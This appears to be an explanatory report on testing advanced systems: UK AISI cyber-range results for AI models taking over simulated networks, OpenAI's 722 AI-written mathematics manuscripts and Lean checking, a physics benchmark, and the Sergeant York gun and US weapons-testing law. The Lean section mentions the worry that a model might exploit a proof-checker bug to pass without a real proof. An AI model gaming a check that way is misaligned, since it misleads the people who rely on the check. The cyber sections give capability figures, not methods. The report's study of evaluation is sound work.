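AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that this let AISI compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier systems. Many of the tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must exploit a security weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A program can score these puzzles because each has a clear right answer, but each tests only one skill. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that such puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring a real attacker would face.

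AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers. To complete one, a model has to carry out a long attack in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The first range AISI built, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that starts inside a small company's network and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, but this is a rough baseline because AISI does not report timing people on the range.

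Small error rates add up over 32 steps, so even a model that is good at each step may rarely finish. AISI runs each model several times and reports both how often it finishes and how many steps it completes on average. The average helps distinguish a model that always fails at the beginning from one that nearly succeeds. It does not show why a model stopped, and The Decoder points out that a model may fail because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep track of a long plan.

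The completion rate also affects the cost of a successful attack. If one run costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying will spend c/p on average to succeed once. For example, a model that costs $100 per run and succeeds three times in ten costs about $333 per success.

### The April test of Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

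Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true completion rate between 7% and 65%, at 95% confidence, so the test showed that the model could finish the attack but not how reliably. The result may also understate the model's ability, because AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens and the model was still making more progress with larger budgets up to that limit.

AISI's result supports Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance in hacking. But AISI did not check whether Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws. It tested the model's ability to attack a network that AISI had deliberately made vulnerable, while Anthropic's main claim was about unknown flaws in software that experts had studied for years.

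The range also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

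A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two equally good versions could differ by at least 3 runs on The Last Ones about one time in four. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

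The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

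### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises similar networks, so the firm benefits from publicity about them, but AISI ran the test and published the results.

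In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that this one had stronger security and no deliberate way in. The models had to discover a route that the designers did not know about. In November AISI gave three OpenAI models the task, and on 1 December it published these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
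|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to completing The Last Ones but failed Zero Energy, which suggests that Zero Energy is harder. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better prompts.

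Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. The costs cover the use of the model, and because every run succeeded, the cost per run is roughly the cost per success. Many headlines quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Like Anthropic's $50 run, this was the best of many, so the median of $168 is a better guide to what an attempt would cost.

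Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. The results include no human baseline, so they do not show whether a skilled team would have been faster or slower than the models.

AISI also reported that the models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, if without human help the model can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many important, well-secured systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to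 the second ability.

### What the result means for a defended company

Several conditions of the test differed from those an attacker would face:

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The public version would refuse many of the same requests |
| No security team was watching | The models could work for hours without anyone stopping them |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems | They did not have to break in from outside, though they still had no login details |
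| The models had no internet access | They could not look things up or download tools |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Could help or hinder: fewer ways in, but less to search |

Turning the safeguards off is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a model can do, since safeguards can fail. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are for single requests, and an attack like the one on Zero Energy would need many answers in a row. OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious use.

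The setup error is harder to correct for. AISI says the models effectively started with a foothold. Real attackers often get one, for instance by stealing an employee's password, so the test is still realistic for the later part of an attack. It does not show that either model could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Zero Energy did have automated security controls. AISI's result shows that both models, with their safeguards off and starting from inside, could reliably take over one carefully secured network when no people were defending it. This is a serious warning for a company that depends on software controls and has nobody watching at night. The test does not show whether the models could avoid detection by a round-the-clock security team, or keep their access once somebody noticed them.

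The 12 runs also tested only one network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra was consistent on Zero Energy, but another company's network might have no route that the model could find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, gives some idea of how much the target matters. GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but on challenges using real software and hardware it succeeded at 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, and it solved none in the top "Elite" category.

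Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several models to search for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can help people find weaknesses in a defended system, but the exercise did not test whether a model could exploit them alone while a security team tried to stop it.

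Attacks on real companies do not yet show whether the strongest models can defeat a good defence. In September the NCSC had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. By 24 November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models.

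The NCSC acted without waiting for that evidence. On the day AISI published its results, the agency called them "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and install security updates within hours. Those precautions are worth taking even if a good security team would have detected both models.

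## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Anthropic kept secret most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so outsiders could check few of them. Mathematical results are easier to check, because a company can publish a proof in full and readers can verify it without using the model that wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. A year earlier it had to retract a much smaller claim about mathematics.

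In that earlier case, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a public website. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this and deleted or revised their posts.

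The solutions were real, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the mistake. Someone had to check whether the problems were still unsolved.

AI systems started solving such problems soon afterwards. Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reports that several entries on the list moved from "open" to "solved" within weeks, many with credit to AI. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

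### The October 2026 release

OpenAI posted the 722 manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI had warned in the release that some results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

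Within a day, serious errors came to light in three of the 722 manuscripts. That 0.4% is not an error rate, because it includes only the errors found in that time. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 papers that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level.

Errors can also spread, because some of the manuscripts build on others. One of the most important gives a 62-page argument that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of the same kind as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so verifying it also requires checking those two papers.

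### What Lean guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An ordinary paper skips steps that an expert can fill in, and mistakes in those steps can go unnoticed. A formal proof includes every step, which makes it far too long for most people to check by hand, so mathematicians use software.

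Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. The author writes a statement in code, then a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved. If a plus sign should have been a minus, the next step will not follow and Lean will reject the proof. The three papers OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker with a formal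 proof of its correctness. Mathematicians turned to it in November, when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem about prime numbers for more than a century.

Lean therefore settles whether a proof is correct, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that these include 0 in Lean. The formal statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

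That slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code's definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number, but the proof would establish nothing about actual primes.

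Some statements are much harder to check than others. One of October's main results was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced, have real part 1/2. The October paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a library that human experts check. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised the same month, relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. In mid-November, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

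The Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of 300 formalised main results, or 42% of the 719 papers left after the withdrawals. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that for about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and may have published before all the code was ready. By Xena's count, Lean supports the main theorem in about 250 cases.

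Running the check can also take more memory than a reader has. Anthropic's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and the blogger behind Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are much smaller, and a reader can check them with an ordinary computer and some knowledge of Lean. Even so, by mid-November nobody had systematically gone through the code in OpenAI's release, although the blogger saw no reason to expect failures.

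If the code compiles and its statement matches the paper's, the theorem is proved, regardless of who published it or how many attempts came before. Few other company showcases contain results that can be verified this way.

### How often the model succeeds

A correct proof shows that the model solved one problem. A reader also needs to know how many problems it tried to estimate its chances on the next. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described the company's earlier release, in August, as "a selection of ten results". Readers had only a rumour, passed on by the pseudonymous theHigherGeometer (2026), that the company had tried about 500 problems. That would be a success rate of 2%.

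In October OpenAI itself disclosed that the model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate depends on what counts as a success. The table uses the shares that Leech and colleagues took from OpenAI's classification of the results.

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
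|---|---|---|
| A solution or any substantial progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a solved special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |

With 4,000 problems, chance could shift the 9.3% by only about one percentage point either way. The choice of problems matters far more. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of the problems were a short step from known results and the model made progress on 30% of them, while the other 3,000 needed a new idea and it made progress on 2.4%. The total would be 300 + 72 = 372 problems, the number OpenAI reported. The same model would have scored 30% if OpenAI had tried only the first group and 2.4% if it had tried only the second. Real rates vary just as widely. Leech and colleagues contrast October's 9% with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

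The solved problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. That is at least 18% of those the model was given from the list, about twice its overall rate. This suggests that the model did not succeed mainly on obscure problems that few people had tried. However, AI systems ranked the problems, and important problems are not necessarily difficult. OpenAI may also have worked harder on famous problems. It says that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure.

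*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the others came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Each success took almost 11 attempts, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still little for a mathematics research paper, which can take a person months.

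The day after the release, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that outsiders did not know the procedure, and wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that "we know nothing about the failure rate". His claim about the failure rate is too strong, since OpenAI had given the total. His objection about the procedure is fair, because a single prompt can start a long process with many internal attempts, and OpenAI published its prompts, with summaries of the model's reasoning, for only ten results.

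Because the model is unreleased, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment to confirm the 9% figure, though anyone can check the theorems. A group of leading mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences.

A better way to measure a success rate is to let someone else choose the problems. OpenAI did this in February, when it ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside mathematicians, and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The number of problems was fixed in advance, but ten are too few for a precise rate.

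### TheoPhysEval and its answer key

Marcus also wondered whether the ability would carry over to subjects other than mathematics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) partly answer this for theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*, which tests models that anyone can buy. They collected 50 calculations from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. None of the answers was publicly available at the time. Many contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it, for instance by moving it from five dimensions to four, so that a solver had to find the original method, understand it and adapt it. The researchers estimate, without having timed anyone, that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

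Each problem has a numerical answer that a program can grade and that is very hard to guess. The researchers asked the specialists for the hardest problems they could think of, but did not drop any for being solvable by an AI. They ran each system once with web search and once without.

| Model | Correct of 50, with web search | Without | Cost per problem, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
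| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

If the 50 problems were a random sample of such calculations, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's true success rate would run from 89% to almost 100%. Its lead over Opus could be due to chance. GLM scored better without web access largely because, in the run with web access, an early sign error in one group of linked problems made its later answers wrong.

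This measurement of Astra is independent, but it covers a narrower skill than the 722 manuscripts do. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. They found that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when stuck.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong, and with 50 problems, each wrong answer lowered the score by two percentage points. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The audit of FrontierMath showed that errors in answer keys are not rare in tests this hard. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and all the other models failed it too.

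The researchers found these errors because Astra's answers differed from the key. An answer that matched a wrong key would have been marked correct and gone unchecked, so these corrections could raise Astra's score but not lower it. Astra and a specialist are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but they could make the same mistake, especially since some specialists had used AI to help solve their problems. Having a second specialist solve each problem without AI before the test would catch more of these errors, but would add about a day's work per problem.

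## The Sergeant York gun and the US rules for testing weapons

Anyone with a suitable computer can check a formal proof, but a realistic weapons test needs soldiers, aircraft and a firing range, which usually only the buyer can provide. In the United States, the military service that wants a weapon also runs most of its tests, so it has a reason to hope for a good result. The US Army developed the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun from 1977 to 1985. By the time the gun failed a realistic test, Congress had created an independent office to oversee such tests.

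The Army wanted the gun to protect its tanks from aircraft, especially Soviet helicopters. The gun had two 40-millimetre cannon on a tank chassis and a crew of three, and it used radar and a computer to find targets, identify them and aim. Engineers had written its rules by hand, whereas modern AI learns from data. But its buyers faced a similar question about whether a machine that could pick out targets on a test range would also do so in battle.

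### Production before testing

The fullest official account is *Sergeant York* (1986) by GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The Army hoped to get the gun into service in about six and a half years by leaving its builders alone and putting off many tests until production had begun. In January 1978 it hired Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics to build competing prototypes. For 29 months, Army officials did little more than read the companies' reports and hold a two-day review each quarter. The companies had to meet 12 firm requirements but could give up any of 43 others to save money. Ford, for example, left out night vision. To limit the risk, both had to use proven parts, including the chassis of an existing tank.

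The shoot-off between the two guns began in June 1980. The guns arrived so unfinished that the Army cancelled a 30-day demonstration planned before it. The tests ended two months late and revealed many faults in both guns. GAO had already advised the Army to develop both further before choosing one, but the Pentagon replied that the extra durability tests were unlikely to affect the choice. The Army chose Ford's gun in May 1981.

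Ford's contract let the Army order guns at fixed prices in three yearly batches, starting in May 1982. Each order was due by a set date, regardless of test results. The first two batches came to 146 guns at a target price of $789 million, or $5.4 million each. Officials risked losing that price if they waited, and GAO concluded that this pushed them to keep ordering despite serious technical problems.

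A check in the winter of 1981–82 found that Ford had not fixed all the faults seen in the shoot-off, but the Army still ordered the first 50 guns. Army testers then abandoned a seven-month reliability trial because the prototype was unfit for testing. In January 1983 GAO called for a progress report on reliability before the next order, which the Army placed that year.

Congress did not always learn how little testing the Army had done. In *Statement of Henry W. Connor*, GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, Connor (1984) described a durability test in which the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive the gun 4,000 miles. The gun fired about 3,600 rounds and, because parts kept failing, travelled less than 300 miles. The summary for Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer events than planned.

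### Failed demonstrations and disputed hits

People remember the Sergeant York mainly for two stories. In one, during an Army demonstration for officers and members of Congress, the gun locked on to something in the stands instead of its target and swung its cannon towards the guests. We Are The Mighty, a website that tells military stories for a general audience, adds that several visitors were hurt as they scrambled away. In the other, the radar mistook a latrine's ventilation fan for a helicopter. This is technically plausible, because a radar can recognise a helicopter by the echo from its turning blades, and a fan has turning blades too.

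Both stories are anecdotes. The latrine story dates back at least to the gun's cancellation, when The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Scrapping the York gun* joked that the gun had threatened latrines more than aircraft. GAO's 1986 history mentions neither story, but it is about how the Army bought the gun, so there was little reason to include them.

The evidence is better for more ordinary failures during demonstrations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun designed to protect ground troops* (1985) reported that the gun often jammed and that it malfunctioned during several well-publicised demonstrations for congressional observers and the press. The radar could not reliably track even slow helicopters flying low.

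Some of the gun's successes were also disputed. According to Defense Media Network, Dennis Smith, a Republican congressman from Oregon, accused the Army of faking results, including in tests where the target drones carried radar reflectors. The reflectors alone do not prove the accusation, because a reflector can be a fair way to make a small drone look like a full-sized aircraft on radar. However, a reflector that is too large makes the target unrealistically easy to find.

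In July 1984 the Army held a test under more realistic conditions, on the orders of the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Connor told the Senate that it lasted five days and used three guns, and that Ford's staff helped to maintain and repair the guns and process the data. The guns hit moving targets and tracked several aircraft at once. But they had trouble keeping up with the Army's tanks, coping with jamming at longer distances and staying in working order. GAO later called the results inconclusive, because the conditions were not realistic enough and there were too few trials. Weinberger put off the third order until the Army had run a full test.

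### The mock battles of 1985

The Army ran two kinds of test over the following year. A *developmental test* checks a design against its specification, usually under controlled conditions, and the contractor may take part. In an *operational test*, the government has typical users operate the weapon in realistic conditions to find out whether it is effective, meaning it does its job in combat, and suitable, meaning ordinary units can keep it working.

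In the developmental test, which ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87%. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, and the operational test revealed further problems with upkeep. A launch announcement could present the 87% as an excellent result and leave out these problems.

| Measure | Kind of test | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
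| Average time between failures, whole gun | Developmental | 37 hours | 21 hours |
| Average time between failures, power and actuation system | Developmental | 260 hours | 36 hours |
| Share of time ready for use | Operational | 90% | 64% at most |
| Average repair time | Operational | 0.5 to 1 hour, depending on where the repair took place | 2 hours |

If failures occur at a steady rate, a gun that averages m hours between failures has a probability of e^(−t/m) of running for t hours without one. The specification implied a 52% chance of running for 24 hours without a failure, and the gun's actual record implied a 32% chance. The 64% readiness figure also left out time spent waiting for spare parts and other support. With that time included, the Army's test agency estimated that the gun would be ready only 33% of the time.

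The operational test, from April to June 1985, consisted of 51 valid half-hour mock battles. It used a sensible baseline, the Vulcan gun the Army already had. The Sergeant York would count as effective if it cut the losses of the troops it was protecting by 27% to 36% compared with the Vulcan. This measured what the Army needed, whereas a gun could have scored well on a count of aircraft hit even if it fired too late to protect the troops.

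GAO describes four assessments of the results, which did not agree:

| Who assessed the test | How | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Army centre that ran the experiments | Gave most weight to more than 1,200 chances to engage an aircraft | Ineffective |
| The Army's operational test agency | Left out battles in which the aircraft posed no threat | Met the standard, though the standard had limitations |
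| The Army Secretary's office | Used the results of the battles | Significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults to correct |
| The Pentagon's new test office | Reviewed the same data as the Army | Better than the Vulcan, but ineffective and unsuitable |

Each method has a weakness. Fifty-one battles are a small sample for such varied conditions, but 1,200 chances to engage provide less evidence than 1,200 separate trials would, because those within one battle share the same crew, weather and terrain. Leaving out battles without a threat is reasonable, but defining such battles before anyone sees the results is safer. The Pentagon objected to the suggestion that the Army's verdict had become more favorable as it moved up the ranks. It said that the first assessment was a quick look and that later ones had better data. That may explain why the Army's assessments differed, but not why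 the independent office reached a harsher verdict than the Army.

Weinberger accepted the independent verdict and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985. Jack Krings, the director of the new test office, told Time that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat". Ford had delivered 64 of the planned 614 guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser* reports that the government had spent $1.8 billion of an expected $4.8 billion. GAO's lower total of $4.04 billion covers only buying the guns.

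Ford had guaranteed to correct any failure to meet the specifications without raising the price. The guarantee did not cover performance in the mock battles, so the Army could not have made Ford fix the gun's most serious weakness. The final tests cost $54 million, according to Time. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reported that Weinberger expected to save $3 billion by cancelling the gun, so the tests cost less than 2% of the expected savings.

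### The case for the gun

The Army argued that the gun's worst failures involved helicopters hovering farther away than it was designed to shoot. According to FAS's *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD*, the Soviet Union was giving its helicopters longer-range missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Weinberger suggested the cannon had never had enough range. This is a fair defence of Ford, which built roughly what the Army had ordered, but it does little to justify buying another 550 guns, since enemy pilots would have stayed out of range.

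The programme's managers also had some success in limiting costs and delays. Costs had stayed relatively stable, which GAO called a significant achievement, though Weinberger cancelled the gun before the Army had to negotiate a price without the fixed-price options. The gun would have entered service about ten years after the programme began, well behind schedule but faster than the average of nearly 12 years for seven other large Army weapons. The Army had bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a rocket launcher, under a similar plan and had it in service in just over six years. The launcher was a simpler weapon that did not have to find or follow moving targets, and its schedule left time for an operational test before full production.

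Five days before Weinberger decided to cancel the gun, senior Army officials warned him that a sudden stop would be wasteful. The Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) found that parts worth hundreds of millions of dollars had gone to scrap. The newspaper's *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) later concluded that Weinberger had apparently done Ford a favour. Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* pointed out that the Army still lacked a good weapon against the new helicopters. FAS counts the gun among four successive Army air-defence systems cancelled over three decades, so the task itself may have been very hard.

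### The law on operational tests

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in September 1983, two years before the cancellation. Senator Warren's office (2026) names the Sergeant York's early test failures as one reason, along with rifles that had jammed in Vietnam. The President appoints the director with the Senate's approval, and the director can give the defence secretary an opinion without clearing it with anyone else. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". The Army, Navy and Air Force still conduct the tests, and the director approves their plans and judges the results.

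The main rules are in section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. A copy of the section that its publisher checked on 12 November 2026, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, lists no amendment since 2021. For major weapons, the rules work as follows:

- The director must approve the test plan in writing before the test starts, and decides how many weapons to buy for it.
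- Nobody who works for the contractor may help conduct the test. The exception is for work that the Pentagon also plans to give the contractor's staff in combat, such as repairs.
- The contractor may not help to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance.
- Computer models, simulations and design documents do not count as an operational test on their own.
- The director then reports whether the test was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
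- The Pentagon may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the test is complete and both the defence secretary and Congress's defence committees have the report.

Ford's staff processed the data in the five-day test of 1984. These rules would have barred them from doing so in an official operational test, and would have allowed them to repair the guns only if the Army had planned to rely on Ford's staff for repairs in war. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Major systems and munitions programs*, requires realistic tests before full production. These tests measure how well a weapon survives attack, or how well a missile or munition destroys its target.

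The law requires a report, but a defence secretary can still buy a weapon that the director has judged ineffective, as long as Congress knows. The Pentagon can also send a weapon into use before the final production decision, in which case the report must follow as soon as practicable. Because low-rate production comes before the test, a service can spend a lot of money before it learns of a serious fault. GAO raised this problem in 1986 and recommended that accelerated programmes be checked for major shortcomings before even the first guns go into production.

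### Technology readiness levels

An operational test comes near the end of development, when changes are expensive. Since around 2000, the Pentagon has used *technology readiness levels*, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised, to judge earlier whether a technology is ready.

| Level | What its developers have shown | Example: a radar that recognises helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The principle is sound, and a first experiment supports it | Turning blades give a distinctive echo in the laboratory |
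| 4–5 | The main parts work together, first in a laboratory and then in more realistic conditions | The radar and computer pick out a helicopter's echo from recordings, then outdoors |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Engineers track a helicopter over a test range |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Soldiers track dodging helicopters from a moving vehicle, among hills and trees and under jamming |
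| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | The production model meets its requirements |
| 9 | The system has worked in real missions | Units have used it in combat |

The step from level 6 to level 7 is often the hardest. A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that engineers expect to matter, while an operational environment also includes conditions they did not think of. The Sergeant York's proven parts would have scored high in the vehicles and aircraft they came from, but those scores do not carry over to a new combination. GAO found that combining the parts and using them for a job they were not designed for was harder than the Army had expected. The mock battles of 1985 were the first attempt to assess the whole gun in a realistic battlefield setting, so by today's definitions the gun had not reached level 7 when the Army ordered 146 of them.

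In 2006 Congress required the official approving a major programme for development to certify that its technology had worked in a relevant environment (technology readiness level 6), unless the Pentagon waived the rule. GAO has long argued for level 7. In its 2006 review of major weapons, development costs had grown by about 5% on average in programmes that began with mature technology and by about 35% in those that did not. Some of that gap may reflect the programmes' ambition, since ambitious programmes are more likely both to need new technology and to run over budget. The Sergeant York does not add to this evidence, because its costs stayed stable while its performance fell short.

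The levels fit poorly with learned software, which works out its rules from examples, as when a program learns to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled photographs. An engine that has run well in one desert will probably run well in another, but a recogniser trained on summer photographs may fail in snow, or when the enemy covers its tanks with a new kind of net, even though no part of it has broken. The same recogniser might therefore be at level 7 in one place and level 5 in another.

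Learned software also changes more often than hardware. Developers may retrain it every few weeks, and each new version can lose abilities that the old one had. A test of one version is therefore limited evidence about another, as with the two versions of OpenAI's o3. The same problem applies to the commercial AI models the armed forces now buy. The scale also records only that a prototype worked in certain conditions, not how often it worked. A single successful demonstration could support a claim to level 7 even if the true success rate were as low as 5%.

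A related problem is that the testing law relies on a pause between small batches and full production, which software doesn't have because a copy costs almost nothing. In December 2025 Congress created an alternative test pathway. War on the Rocks reports that certain software programmes and fast-moving projects may use it, though none is guaranteed access.

### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to cut its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. Military Times reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and later rose to 45. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the original 126 posts had been filled. The table shows the total and the posts in five areas, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*,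 published in June 2026.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
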